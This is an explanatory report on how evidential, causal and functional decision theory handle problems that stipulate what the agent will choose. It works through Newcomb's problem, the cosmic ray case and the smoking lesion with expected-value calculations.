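# How Functional and Evidential Decision Theory Treat Problems That State What the Agent Will Choose

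## What the theories compute and what a problem statement can fix

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what she believes and what she wants. Philosophers compare rival theories using short invented cases. Each case has a problem statement, which fixes the options, the payoffs and the facts that the agent is to take as given. Philosophers then work out what a follower of each theory would do. Usually the statement describes the agent's surroundings and leaves the choice to her. Some statements also include a fact about the choice itself, which this report calls a stipulation about the choice. For example, a statement may say that the agent takes the larger sum only if her brain has malfunctioned, or that a predictor who cannot err has foreseen her payment. Followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) and of functional decision theory (FDT) treat such stipulations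 very differently. Both theories are usually compared with causal decision theory (CDT).

Nate Soares, who developed FDT with Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a short example. An agent can choose a cookie or a bonk on the head, and the problem states that she will choose the bonk. Which should she choose? If she likes cookies, she will reach for the cookie, which makes the problem statement false. It is then unclear what she gets, because the payoffs list a cookie for that option but the statement rules out her ever taking it. Soares holds that whoever posed the problem still has to specify what happens to an agent who refutes it. Followers of different theories would handle this case differently because their theories calculate different things.

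### Newcomb's problem and the three formulas

In 1960 the physicist William Newcomb invented the standard case for telling the theories apart, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent standing in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind, and she has since gone away. The agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing").

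Under all three theories, the agent should maximise expected utility. For each act, she multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then picks the act with the highest total. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) writes all three theories as sums over possible states of the world. The values are the same in each sum, and the only term that changes is the probability of a state on the supposition that the agent performs the act, because the theories disagree about how to make that supposition.

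An EDT agent supposes that she learns she has performed the act, on top of everything else she has observed, and asks how well she should then expect things to go. In symbols, with P for her probabilities, x for what she has observed, a for an act, V for the value of the outcome and E for expectation:

EDT(P, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

The vertical bar means "given that". In Newcomb's problem the agent has seen nothing that bears on box B, so she conditions on the act alone. Given that she one-boxes, box B is full with probability 0.99, which makes one-boxing worth $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 here, but give the correct figure in their discussion of FDT.) Given that she two-boxes, box B is full with probability 0.01, which makes two-boxing worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box. One-boxing comes out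 ahead for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, for example, uses a 95% predictor and gets £950,000 for one-boxing and £51,000 for two-boxing.

A CDT agent changes the act in imagination and holds fixed whatever the act does not cause. Yudkowsky and Soares write this with the "do" operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It requires a second ingredient, a graph G whose arrows run from causes to effects:

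CDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

To carry out do(ACT = a), the agent sets ACT to a, follows the arrows forward from it and recomputes the probability of every variable she reaches. All other variables keep their old probabilities. The prediction was made in the past, so the probability that box B is full is some number p whichever act she considers. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so she takes both boxes. A competent predictor will foresee this, so CDT agents nearly always find box B empty.

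FDT agents also intervene, on something else. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function, which takes beliefs and goals as input and gives an act. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world that both work out 6288 + 1048 will both show 7336, although neither influences the other, because both compute the same sum. An accurate predictor stands in that relation to the agent: she works out, in her head or on paper, what the agent's function gives. The FDT agent therefore has a variable in her model for the output of her own function, and she intervenes there:

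FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The equation isn't circular, even though the same name appears on both sides. On the right it labels a variable in the agent's model, and on the left it is the act she ends up with. Her model can include the variable without her knowing its value. Her graph G also needs non-causal arrows from the function's output to her own act and to the predictor's forecast. Soares and Levinstein's slogan for the procedure is "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action," so she sets the function's output. Setting it to "one-box" raises the probability that box B is full to 0.99, and setting it to "two-box" lowers it to 0.01. The expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000 respectively, so she one-boxes.

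EDT and FDT agents get the same numbers here, but for different reasons. For the EDT agent, it is enough that one-boxing is good evidence of a full box. The FDT agent counts the correlation only if something in the world depends on the output of her decision function, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. If a circumstance correlates with her act for some other reason, her graph has no arrow to it and she ignores the correlation, but the EDT agent's probabilities still change. When an act correlates only with what it causes, all three calculations agree.

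Schwarz's textbook gives an argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a friend who helped to fill the boxes has agreed to signal which choice would pay better. She will signal "both" whether box B is empty or full. The agent already knows what the advice would be, so she may as well follow it without waiting for the signal. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this argument changes the agent's act while holding the prediction fixed. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. One-boxers also point out that they tend to leave with a million. Two-boxers answer that one-boxers get the million because of the boxes the predictor set before them, not because they chose well.

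One more difference between the formulas matters a good deal for stipulations about the choice. In the EDT and CDT formulas the observation, OBS = x, stands behind the bar: the agent takes what she has seen as settled and calculates from there. In the FDT formula it does not. There x appears only inside the name of the function. An FDT agent who sees something new responds by intervening on a different variable, the one for her function's output on that input, and she still weighs up situations in which she would never have seen it. (In a version of Newcomb's problem with a transparent box B, Yudkowsky and Soares do write the observation into the FDT expression, but their calculation makes no use of it.)

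*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) rewrites FDT so that the agent intervenes on a whole policy, a rule that gives an act for every observation she might make, including those she will never make. It calls a theory "updateless" if its followers choose policies without conditioning on what they have observed. It also notes that updatelessness can be combined with other theories. An updateless version of EDT, for instance, matches FDT on many of the problems where ordinary EDT does not. When EDT and FDT give different answers, one should therefore ask whether they differ because EDT conditions and FDT intervenes, or because EDT takes the agent's observation as settled and FDT does not.

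### Acts that will not happen

Each formula has the agent compare several acts, though she will perform only one of them. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes the simplest case, a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic world. Given its inputs, the procedure will select exactly one act, and a sufficiently accurate description of the world already determines which. Ranking the alternatives still requires working out what would happen if the procedure selected an act that it will not select. Any theory of choice, including CDT, EDT and FDT, therefore needs some account of acts that never occur.

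EDT's account is conditional probability, and conditional probability gives out at one point. The probability of A given B is a fraction:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

If B has probability zero, the top of the fraction is also zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined, so the agent has no number to compare with the others. Schwarz's textbook therefore restricts the evidential formula to propositions in which the agent has a positive degree of belief. Yudkowsky and Soares add a rule to their formula that an EDT agent does not consider an act to which she gives probability zero.

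The rule has odd results. Suppose an EDT agent can take either $1 or $100 and is certain that she will take the $1. She has no expected value for taking the $100, so she takes the $1, which makes her belief correct. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent who is certain that she will two-box does so, even if the predictor is 99% accurate. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with observing in 1977 that an EDT agent will do anything if her beliefs about what she will do are extreme enough.

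Defenders of EDT reasonably answer that the zero comes from certainty. A sensible agent who is still deciding does not normally know what she will do, so she gives every option some probability, and every fraction then has a value. Soares and Fallenstein reply that a small positive probability makes the fraction defined without making it the right number to act on. If the agent almost never performs an act, something unusual must have caused it when she does, and the conditional probability will reflect that cause. The strength of this reply depends on the case. But even if one accepts the defence in full, it covers only agents who have not been told what they will choose, and a stipulation about the choice can tell them.

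CDT and FDT agents avoid the undefined fraction because an intervention never divides by the probability of the act. The model contains a rule that maps any value of the act to an outcome, and the agent applies that rule whether or not she expects the value to come up. They face other problems, including one that arises if the laws of nature are deterministic. Most people want to hold that if you had chosen otherwise, no law would have been violated and the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. Under determinism, these two claims look incompatible. Schwarz reports the common view that giving up either one makes trouble for CDT. He discusses the philosopher Gallow's attempt to keep both, and is not convinced by it.

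FDT requires the agent to suppose something even stranger, that a function has an output it could not have. A function that outputs "cooperate" on a certain input does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 must equal 7336. A claim about what would be true if a fixed computation had a different output is called a logical counterfactual. Nobody has a general definition of logical counterfactuals, and the FDT formula avoids needing one only because it takes the graph as given.

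### Four kinds of stipulation

A decision problem can specify the agent's choice in at least four ways, and these constrain the agent's beliefs to very different degrees.

The mildest assumption a problem statement can make about the agent's choice is that it is linked to some circumstance. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the prediction matches the act 99 times in 100. Such a link fixes how probable the circumstance is given each act but leaves open which act the agent will perform, so she can believe everything the problem says about the predictor without knowing what she will do.

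A statistic about a population can look like a statement about the agent, but she can learn about herself from it only if she assumes that her choice comes about in the same way as the choices of the people it describes. In the smoking lesion problem, the agent learns that people who smoke tend to have a lesion that also causes cancer. Those people chose for their own reasons, and an agent who decides by calculating expected utilities may have little in common with them.

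An author can also leave the choice unmentioned and report an observation that presupposes it. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver rescues a stranded traveller from the desert only if she judges that the traveller will pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. The traveller chooses whether to pay after they arrive. The description doesn't state that she pays, but if the driver judges people correctly 99% of the time, a traveller who had given herself even odds of paying should, on finding herself in the city, be 99% confident that she will. If the driver is instead a perfect predictor, whose forecast of the choice cannot be wrong, the traveller should be certain. Reporting that she is in the city then has the same effect on her probabilities as stating that she will pay.

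The problem of the cookie and the bonk simply states that the agent will choose the bonk with probability one and the cookie with probability zero. It includes no predictor or lesion to explain why.

Each kind of stipulation enters the three theories' calculations at a different place. The EDT agent includes every stipulation in P and conditions on her act, so a link, a statistic or an announcement affects her decision in proportion to how strongly it bears on that act. The CDT agent removes the connections between her act and everything upstream of it before she calculates. The strength of a correlation hardly matters to the FDT agent. She ignores even a perfect correlation if there is no arrow from her function, but gives some weight to a weak one if there is.

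### Consistency relative to an agent

A stipulation about the choice is a claim about a particular agent, so it can be true of one agent and false of another. To check it for a given agent, we put that agent's decision procedure into the description, give it the beliefs the description supplies, and work out what it does. If the description comes out true, it is consistent relative to that agent.

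In the cookie example, an EDT agent who takes the problem statement at face value gives the cookie probability zero, does not consider it, and chooses the bonk. The description is self-fulfilling, since it is true of her because she believed it. If it had said that she would choose the cookie, she would have chosen the cookie, and it would still have been true. So the fact that a description passes the test relative to an EDT agent doesn't show whether she chose well.

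Now put in a CDT agent. She sets her act to "cookie", reads off a cookie as the result, likes it better than the bonk and takes it. The description is false of her. An FDT agent does the same, so long as nothing in the story besides her own act depends on the output of her function. For both of them the sentence about the bonk is a refutable stipulation, one that the agent would make false by choosing as her theory recommends. (Matters change if someone foresaw the choice and acted on the forecast, as the hitchhiker's driver does.)

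The description of opaque Newcomb can be true of agents that follow any of the three theories. A good predictor can foresee that EDT and FDT agents will take one box and that CDT agents will take two. The agents end up with very different amounts of money, but defenders of each theory can accept the set-up before they start to argue.

A small change to Newcomb's problem can make it impossible for the predictor to be accurate about some agents. MacDermott and colleagues consider a version in which the agent can see into box B before she chooses, and the predictor fills the box if and only if it predicts that she will take only that box. Suppose her policy is to take one box exactly when the million is missing. If the predictor fills the box, she takes both, and if it leaves the box empty, she takes one. Every prediction is therefore wrong, so a problem statement cannot truthfully call the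 predictor highly accurate about this agent. Nor can it say that the predictor is right 99% of the time, because although one wrong prediction would be consistent with that figure, this policy makes the predictor wrong every time. Some authors ban such policies. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to change what the predictor forecasts, from what the agent will do to what she would do on seeing a full box. Every policy specifies what she would do in that case, so the predictor can be accurate about all of them.

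Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar test when explaining how they compare the theories. They consider only agents whose models accurately portray their situation, because if we gave an EDT agent a model in which she is playing checkers when she is actually playing chess, we would learn little about her skill at deciding. If they are right, a case that misdescribes an agent is poor evidence about her theory.

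Some critics might well object that people often act on false beliefs and that a theory of rational choice should advise them too.

That objection has some weight, since an agent who reasons badly from a false description still reasons badly. But critics usually want to make a different complaint, that the theory's followers do badly in situations they can really get into. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the standard even when it works against their own side. They concede that the smoking lesion problem, long a popular argument against EDT, gives the EDT agent false beliefs about how agents like her behave.

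## The cosmic ray: a stated link between the choice and an accident

If a problem statement gives an EDT agent false beliefs about herself, her losses in that problem count for little against EDT. Soares devised a case in which her beliefs are true and she still does badly. It appears in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an edited exchange between him and an anonymous commenter. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

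The agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she normally would. If she learns that this has happened, she must go to the emergency room to check for lasting damage, which costs $1,000. Given only these facts, almost anyone would take the $100, but the problem also states that the agent knows she takes the $100 if and only if a ray has hit her.

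That addition is an indirect stipulation about the choice. Since cosmic rays are so rare, it implies that she almost certainly takes the $1.

### What each agent calculates

The EDT agent conditions on each act in turn. Given that she takes the $100, a ray has hit her and she owes the hospital $1,000, so the act is worth

100 − 1,000 = −900

Given that she takes the $1, no ray has hit her and taking it is worth $1, so she chooses the $1. If no ray hits her, she leaves with $1. If one does, it changes her choice to the $100, and she goes to hospital and ends up $900 worse off. These figures assume that she always finds out about a hit. She therefore takes the $100 exactly when a ray hits her, and her belief about herself was true.

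For the CDT agent, let p be the probability of a hit. Her act doesn't cause the ray, so she holds p fixed:

taking the $100: 100 − 1,000p

taking the $1: 1 − 1,000p

The expected hospital bill is the same on both lines, so taking the $100 is better by $99 for any value of p, and she takes it. If no ray hits her, her choice makes the statement false.

The FDT agent intervenes on the output of her decision function, which a ray can still reverse before she acts. If the output is "$100", she usually gets $100, but with probability p she ends up with the $1 and a hospital bill. If the output is "$1", a ray gives her the $100 and the same bill:

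output "$100": (1 − p) × 100 + p × (1 − 1,000) = 100 − 1,099p

output "$1": (1 − p) × 1 + p × (100 − 1,000) = 1 − 901p

The expected payoff of outputting "$100" exceeds that of outputting "$1" by $99(1 − 2p). If p is one in a million, the difference is a small fraction of a cent less than $99. She therefore outputs "$100", and the statement is false of her too.

The expression 99(1 − 2p) changes sign at p = 1/2. If rays hit more often than not, the FDT agent would do better to output "$1" and rely on the ray to reverse it. She would then take the $100 exactly when a ray hit her, so the stipulation would be true of her. Whether a description is consistent relative to an agent can therefore depend on the numbers in it as well as on her theory. Soares makes the ray extremely rare, so this doesn't affect his case.

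The EDT agent gives up $99, but rays hit her, and she pays the hospital, as often as anyone else. Suppose p is one in a million, and the EDT agent and an agent who outputs "$100" each face the choice a million times. Each should expect one hospital visit. After paying for it, the EDT agent should expect to have $999,099, and the other agent should expect to have $99,998,901.

### Two beliefs that each come true

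Suppose the problem statement had given the EDT agent the opposite belief, that she takes the $1 if and only if a ray has hit her. Taking the $100 would then imply no hit and be worth $100, while taking the $1 would imply a hit and be worth $1 − $1,000 = −$999. She therefore takes the $100. If a ray hits her, it will make her take the $1 instead, just as she believed.

| What the agent believes | EDT value of $100 | EDT value of $1 | EDT agent normally takes | True of the EDT agent? | True of CDT and FDT agents? |
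|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I take the $100 if and only if a ray hits me" | −$900 | $1 | $1 | Yes | No |
| "I take the $1 if and only if a ray hits me" | $100 | −$999 | $100 | Yes | Yes |

No single agent could fit both descriptions, but each is true of an EDT agent who believes it. The two cases differ only in the belief she starts with, which changes her payoff by about $99. CDT and FDT agents take the $100 whichever belief they start with, so only the second description can be true of them.

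Abram Demski, in the essay *coherent care*, develops Soares's idea into a more precise test. Demski treats a decision problem as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a world and a measure of how well the agent did. A problem is "calibrated" for a procedure if the agent's expectations match what happens. The first cosmic ray description is calibrated for EDT but not for CDT or FDT, and the second is calibrated for all three.

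Demski argues that we can fairly criticise a procedure for what it does in any problem calibrated for it, but can compare two procedures only in a problem calibrated for both. By this standard, the cosmic ray case supports a criticism of EDT taken alone. An EDT agent can be entirely right about herself and her surroundings and still get $99 less than she could have, and her formula gives her no reason to prefer the belief that would have served her better. The case can't show that FDT agents outperform EDT agents in a shared situation, because everyone takes the $100 in the one description they can share.

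### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

In the MIRI exchange, Soares brought up the cosmic ray in reply to a commenter who suspected that many problems with perfect predictors are internally inconsistent. If they are, they can't arise, so it hardly matters what a CDT agent would do in them. Soares replied that whether a problem can arise depends on the algorithm the agent runs. Someone can control what an EDT agent does by telling her specific facts about herself. If he tries this on a CDT agent, she takes the $100 and his supposed facts turn out to be false.

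Soares counts this as a success for the CDT agent. In his view, people build and run a decision procedure in order to make bad futures impossible, or at least very unlikely. Consider a program that goes through the available acts, models what would follow from each and outputs the one it ranks highest. Once someone has written that program, it would be a contradiction for it to output an act it ranks lower. He compares this to tax software, whose author arranges the code so that electricity can consistently flow through the transistors only in a way that completes the tax return. An agent that refutes a description of herself losing money has, on this view, done what a decision procedure is for. (Some writers have since used the same thesis to defend EDT.)

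Soares also infers that an agent's situation isn't unfair just because she has to reason about something impossible, as every deterministic agent does when she weighs her options.

Refuting a description is worth something only if the agent does better as a result, and the thesis should be read that way. Every agent refutes any description that says she does something she doesn't do. A perverse agent who always tries to take the smaller sum would refute the second cosmic ray description, on which she normally takes the $100, and would lose $99 by doing so. Demski notes that Soares's title includes the word "bad". Demski thinks it is usually a good sign when an agent doesn't fit a problem, since we can't complain about mistakes she will never be in a position to make. But sometimes the misfit reflects poorly on her procedure.

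Nor should she ignore every link that a problem states. In Death in Damascus, Death tells the agent that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has perfectly predicted which city she will be in, and he will be there. She can stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and she values survival at $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of her choice. If she expects to stay, Aleppo looks safer, and if she expects to flee, Damascus does. She may well spend the $1,000, and she dies either way. An FDT agent recognises that the prediction depends on her decision function, so she stays and keeps the money. Both agents disregard the link between the $100 and the ray, but only the FDT agent takes account of the link between her choice and Death's location. She treats the two links differently because Death's location depends on what her decision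 function outputs and the ray does not.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a game that punishes everybody who takes the $100 in the cosmic ray problem. CDT agents would lose this game, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't count that as evidence against CDT, because a similar game could be invented to make the followers of any theory lose. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. The cosmic ray problem seems fair by this definition, since neither the ray nor the hospital responds to which theory she follows. A defender of EDT might still object that the agent loses because of a belief she already held when the problem began. The strength of that objection depends on how she could have come to hold the belief.

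### Where the belief could come from

Two other versions of the case leave out the stipulation and start from the agent's confidence about what it will do. In the earlier one, by Soares and Fallenstein, an artificial agent is almost certain to take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it has taken the best action, it must be damaged, and it would pay a significant sum to be reset. An agent that reasons evidentially might therefore judge the poor action to be the best. The correlation between the best action and the damage is real, but Soares and Fallenstein call it spurious because it concerns what might cause the agent to take the action, which has no bearing on what would follow if the agent chose it.

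In their version in the FDT paper, Yudkowsky and Soares give the dollar amounts but don't state that the agent takes the $100 only when a ray hits her. They derive this by arguing that if an EDT agent's model of the world has her almost always taking the $1, then cosmic rays must be the reason whenever she takes the $100. She therefore takes the $1 out of fear of the rays, and her fear is justified.

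This argument moves too fast. "Almost always" leaves room for other reasons to take the $100, and the ray is extremely rare. Let q be the agent's probability that she would normally take the $100, and suppose that rays arrive independently of this. She can end up with the $100 either by normal choice without a hit or by a hit that reverses a choice of the $1. So

P(hit | takes $100) = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

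She prefers the $1 only if this probability is more than about 9.9%. At 9.9%, the two acts are worth the same if we ignore the negligible chance of a hit when she takes the $1, because 100 − 1,000 × 0.099 = 1. If p is one in a million, the probability exceeds 9.9% only when q is below about nine in a million.

An agent might be 99.9% sure that she would normally take the $1, which certainly sounds like "almost always". But conditional on her taking the $100, the chance that a ray was responsible is only about one in a thousand, so the $100 is worth about $99 to her and she takes it. Once she realises that she is going to take it, she is no longer confident that she would take the $1, and she adopts the second belief in the table instead. A more common ray would be a greater danger to her. If it struck once in a hundred choices, she would take the $1 whenever q was below about 8%.

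So an EDT agent takes the $1 only if she is extremely confident that she normally does. Her past choices could make her that confident, but they don't explain why she took the $1 the first time. If she had been even modestly uncertain about what she would do, she would have taken the $100. She could try to work out what an EDT agent would do here, but either answer is consistent, and she would have no reason to expect the worse one. Perhaps she formed the habit when the payoffs were different, or a fault in her design gave her the belief. Someone she trusts might also have told her, in which case it matters who that was and what they stood to gain.

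Once she has the belief, though, experience won't easily correct it. *Musings on Exploration*, an essay on how a program can learn about acts it avoids, explains that if an agent is certain it won't take an action, its guesses about the consequences can stay arbitrarily bad, because it never tries the action and finds out. The cosmic ray agent is even worse placed to learn, because she occasionally does take the $100, but only after a hit, and then she sees her fear confirmed by the hospital bill.

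An EDT agent left to herself is therefore unlikely to fall into this trap, but she can do so without being certain of what she will choose. Evidentialists could easily reply to Spohn's observation about extreme beliefs that a sensible agent always allows for some accident that might make her act otherwise. In the cosmic ray case the agent does allow for such an accident, and she turns down the $100 because taking it would be evidence that the accident had happened.

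### Detectors, intentions and random choices

Suppose an EDT agent has a detector that shows no ray has hit her and that none can arrive before she acts. If she gives any probability to taking the $100 without a hit, she can condition on doing so. Her expected payoffs are then $100 for taking the $100 and $1 for taking the $1, so she takes the $100. If she is certain of the stipulation, taking the $100 without a hit has probability zero, so she doesn't consider it. The detector helps less if a ray can still arrive after she reads it.

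Observing her own settled intention would not let her do as well, because she would learn only which row of the table she is in. Evidentialists often argue that self-knowledge removes a misleading correlation, as in the "tickle defence" of EDT in the smoking lesion problem, but here it makes the correlation stronger. A ray reverses whatever she intended, so anyone who knew both her intention and her act could deduce whether it had struck. If she notices that she is about to take the $1, then ending up with the $100 means a ray has hit her, and that act is worth −900. If she notices that she is about to take the $100, ending up with the $1 would mean a hit.

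The CDT agent also needs some self-knowledge to profit from taking the $100. If she took it while still firmly believing that she takes it only after a hit, she would have to conclude that a ray had struck her, go to the emergency room and lose the $900 after all. In Soares's account, she avoids this by rejecting the statement as she takes the money, because she knows she is taking it for a different reason, having just worked out that $100 is more than $1.

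A different remedy is for the EDT agent to occasionally choose at random. Researchers call this exploration, and several have studied it for agents built on logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. Suppose the agent normally takes the $1 but makes herself take the $100 in one choice out of every thousand. If the ray hits once in a million choices, only about one in a thousand of her $100 choices will follow a hit. On that evidence, taking the $100 is worth about $99, so she starts taking it normally, and the first description is no longer true of her. Whenever she explores and no ray interferes, she also leaves with $99 more than usual. However, she has to explore often enough relative to how often the ray hits. If she explored only once in a million choices, half of her $100 choices would follow a hit, taking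 the $100 would be worth −$400, and she would keep taking the $1.

Exploration works well here partly because an occasional bad action does little harm and random actions have the same consequences as deliberate ones. Nobody is predicting the agent, and $100 that she takes at random is worth as much as $100 that she takes on purpose. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* warns that even a rare bad action could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions, and that an action triggered by the exploration rule can have different consequences from the same action taken because the agent judged it best. In Newcomb's problem, her random choices would be poor evidence about her deliberate ones. As *Predictable Exploration* explains, they show what happens when she takes an act unpredictably, whereas the predictor responds to what she does predictably.

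It is also unsatisfying to need a random device to learn that $100 is better than $1. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* calls exploration "a hack" and holds that good decisions shouldn't require a trembling hand, meaning a chance of slipping into an act one didn't choose. The cosmic ray is a trembling hand that gives every act a positive probability for the EDT agent. That is all the conditional formula strictly needs, but the formula still gives her the wrong number.

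### The evidentialist's best answer

An evidentialist could accept the result. The agent knows that whenever she takes the $100 she ends up $900 worse off, and she acts on that knowledge. This position is coherent but hard to find attractive, since an agent who has not been hit by a ray would have lost nothing by taking the $100.

She has a better answer, which is that she should evaluate deciding to take the $100 rather than taking it. The ray interferes between her decision and her movement, so only the decision is fully hers to choose. If she conditions on the decision, and believes that rays strike at the same rate whatever she decides, then deciding to take the $100 is worth 100 − 1,099p and deciding to take the $1 is worth 1 − 901p. She gets the same figures as the FDT agent, without intervening on anything. Her confidence that she will decide on the $1 no longer matters, provided she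 isn't certain, so the threshold of nine in a million disappears.

A critic can reply that the ray might corrupt the agent's deliberation as well as her movements, since in Soares's description it strikes her brain. If she believes that her healthy deliberation always favours the $1, then deciding to take the $100 is again a sign of damage. She could respond by redefining her options once more, and condition on what her decision procedure outputs when it runs properly. That output is no evidence about whether a ray has hit her brain, so she again prefers the $100. But she is now evaluating the same thing as the FDT agent, and has given up much of what made EDT distinctive.

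She still fails if she is completely certain. If she is sure of the original stipulation and sure that a ray reverses her normal choice, she must conclude that her normal choice is the $1. She must then give probability zero to deciding on the $100, so she has no expected value for it, however she defines the option. An FDT agent with the same certainty can still set the output of her function to "$100", see that it is worth more, and choose it.

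## The smoking lesion: a stated statistic about people who choose alike

In the cosmic ray case, the agent learns something about herself from the problem statement. In the smoking lesion, a case from the philosopher Brian Skyrms (1980), she learns a statistic about other people and has to work out what it implies about her. In this imaginary case, smoking harms nobody. Smokers often get a fatal lung cancer, but only because some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and also causes the cancer. The agent would enjoy smoking and can't observe whether she has the lesion. Should she smoke?

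Yudkowsky and Soares value smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000. In their version, 99% of people with the lesion get cancer, as do 1% of people without it. The table below applies those rates to an invented population of 10,000. In this population, 2,000 people have the lesion, and 80% of them smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else.

| Group | People | Die of cancer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
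| Lesion, smoke | 1,600 | 1,584 | 99% |
| Lesion, abstain | 400 | 396 | 99% |
| No lesion, smoke | 1,600 | 16 | 1% |
| No lesion, abstain | 6,400 | 64 | 1% |
| All smokers | 3,200 | 1,600 | 50% |
| All abstainers | 6,800 | 460 | 6.8% |

Among people with the lesion, smokers and abstainers die at the same rate, and the same holds among people without it. The death rates of smokers and abstainers differ only when the two groups are pooled.

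### What each theory recommends

The EDT agent doesn't know which group she is in, so she uses the pooled rates as her probabilities:

smoking: 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $501,000

abstaining: 0.932 × 1,000,000 = about $932,000

She abstains. She would do so whenever smoking raised her probability of cancer by more than a tenth of a percentage point, because $1,000 is a thousandth of $1,000,000.

Smoking doesn't cause cancer in this problem, so the CDT agent holds her probability of cancer fixed. Whatever that probability is, smoking is worth $1,000 more than abstaining, so she smokes.

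To apply FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares have to specify how the lesion influences the choice, and they suppose that it sets the agent's tastes. People with the lesion value smoking at $1,000, and people without it value smoking at −$1. Each set of tastes has its own decision function, so the lesion determines which function the agent runs, though she can't tell which one it is. Setting the output of the function for people who like smoking to "smoke" doesn't change the probability that she has the lesion, and it changes what she does only if she has it. The expected gain from smoking is therefore $1,000 times the probability that she has the lesion, or $200 if one person in five has it.

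An EDT agent can't distinguish this case from Newcomb's problem, because her calculation is the same with smoking in place of two-boxing and death in place of an empty box. Yudkowsky argued in 2010 that the cases must differ, because a CDT agent would treat them differently if she could commit to a choice in advance. She would commit to one-boxing before the predictor made its forecast, since that would cause the predictor to forecast one-boxing, but she wouldn't commit to not smoking, since that would have no effect on the lesion.

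### A population of evidentialists

Now suppose that all 10,000 people follow EDT, share the same preferences and evidence, and believe the table. They all do the same calculation and abstain. The lesion still kills 2,060 people, as before, but that is now 20.6% of abstainers instead of 6.8%. The table is false for this group, because smoking can't be more common among people with the lesion when nobody smokes.

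This is why Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the case misleads the EDT agent. To make her beliefs accurate, we would have to surround her with people who decide in some other way, and keep her ignorant of both that fact and her own desires. They discuss the case only because it is historically important, and recommend that philosophers abandon it. Abram Demski also calls it ill-posed in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*.

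This defect is worse than any in the cosmic ray case, where the EDT agent took the $1 and was right about herself. Here, abstaining doesn't make her belief true. Suppose the evidentialists had accurate statistics about their own population, and that a few of them smoked by accident, equally often with and without the lesion. Smokers and abstainers would then die at the same rate, smoking would be worth $1,000 more, and everyone would choose to smoke. The occasional accidental abstainer would die at that rate too, so the new statistics would give them no reason to stop.

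A critic could place a single EDT agent among ordinary people, of whom the table is true. But if we put one such agent in each of 1,000 towns, about 206 of them will die, rather than the 68 they expected. They wrongly treated their neighbours' frequencies as their own probabilities. Critics complain that EDT has no rule for which frequencies an agent should adopt. She may have no data on people who decide as she does, and if she counts everybody, she abstains. Evidentialists reply that every theory needs a model to get from data about others to a forecast about oneself, and that somebody has to draw the CDT agent's causal graph too. That seems fair, but it means that much of the causal reasoning missing from the EDT formula returns when the agent sets her probabilities.

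One could try to keep the statistic true by letting the lesion override people's decisions. Suppose it makes 1% of those who have it smoke regardless of what they decide. In a population of evidentialists, 20 people then smoke, all of them with the lesion, and 99% of smokers die compared with about 20% of abstainers. The EDT agent abstains, and her belief is true. But this is the cosmic ray case with the lesion in place of the ray, and she can again respond by evaluating her decision instead of her movement. *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* points out that if the lesion interferes with reasoning itself, the question becomes ill-defined, because some strategies may not be open to her.

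### The tickle defence

An older defence of EDT, the tickle defence, accepts the statistic but denies that it bears on the agent's choice. Suppose the lesion promotes smoking only by producing a craving, and the 3,200 smokers in the table are exactly the people who felt it. An agent who notices the craving already has a 50% chance of cancer. Abstaining won't lower her chance to 6.8%, because that is the rate among people who abstained because they had no craving. She learned of her risk from the craving, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it. For her, smoking is worth $501,000 and abstaining $500,000, so she smokes. This defence explains why the Alignment Forum's wiki article *Smoking Lesion* attributes abstaining only to "naive" EDT.

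The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a lesion can influence a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows what those are, she has what Eells called a metatickle, and her act gives no further evidence about the lesion, whether or not she feels anything in particular. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, held a similar view about the beliefs and desires she has when she finishes deliberating.

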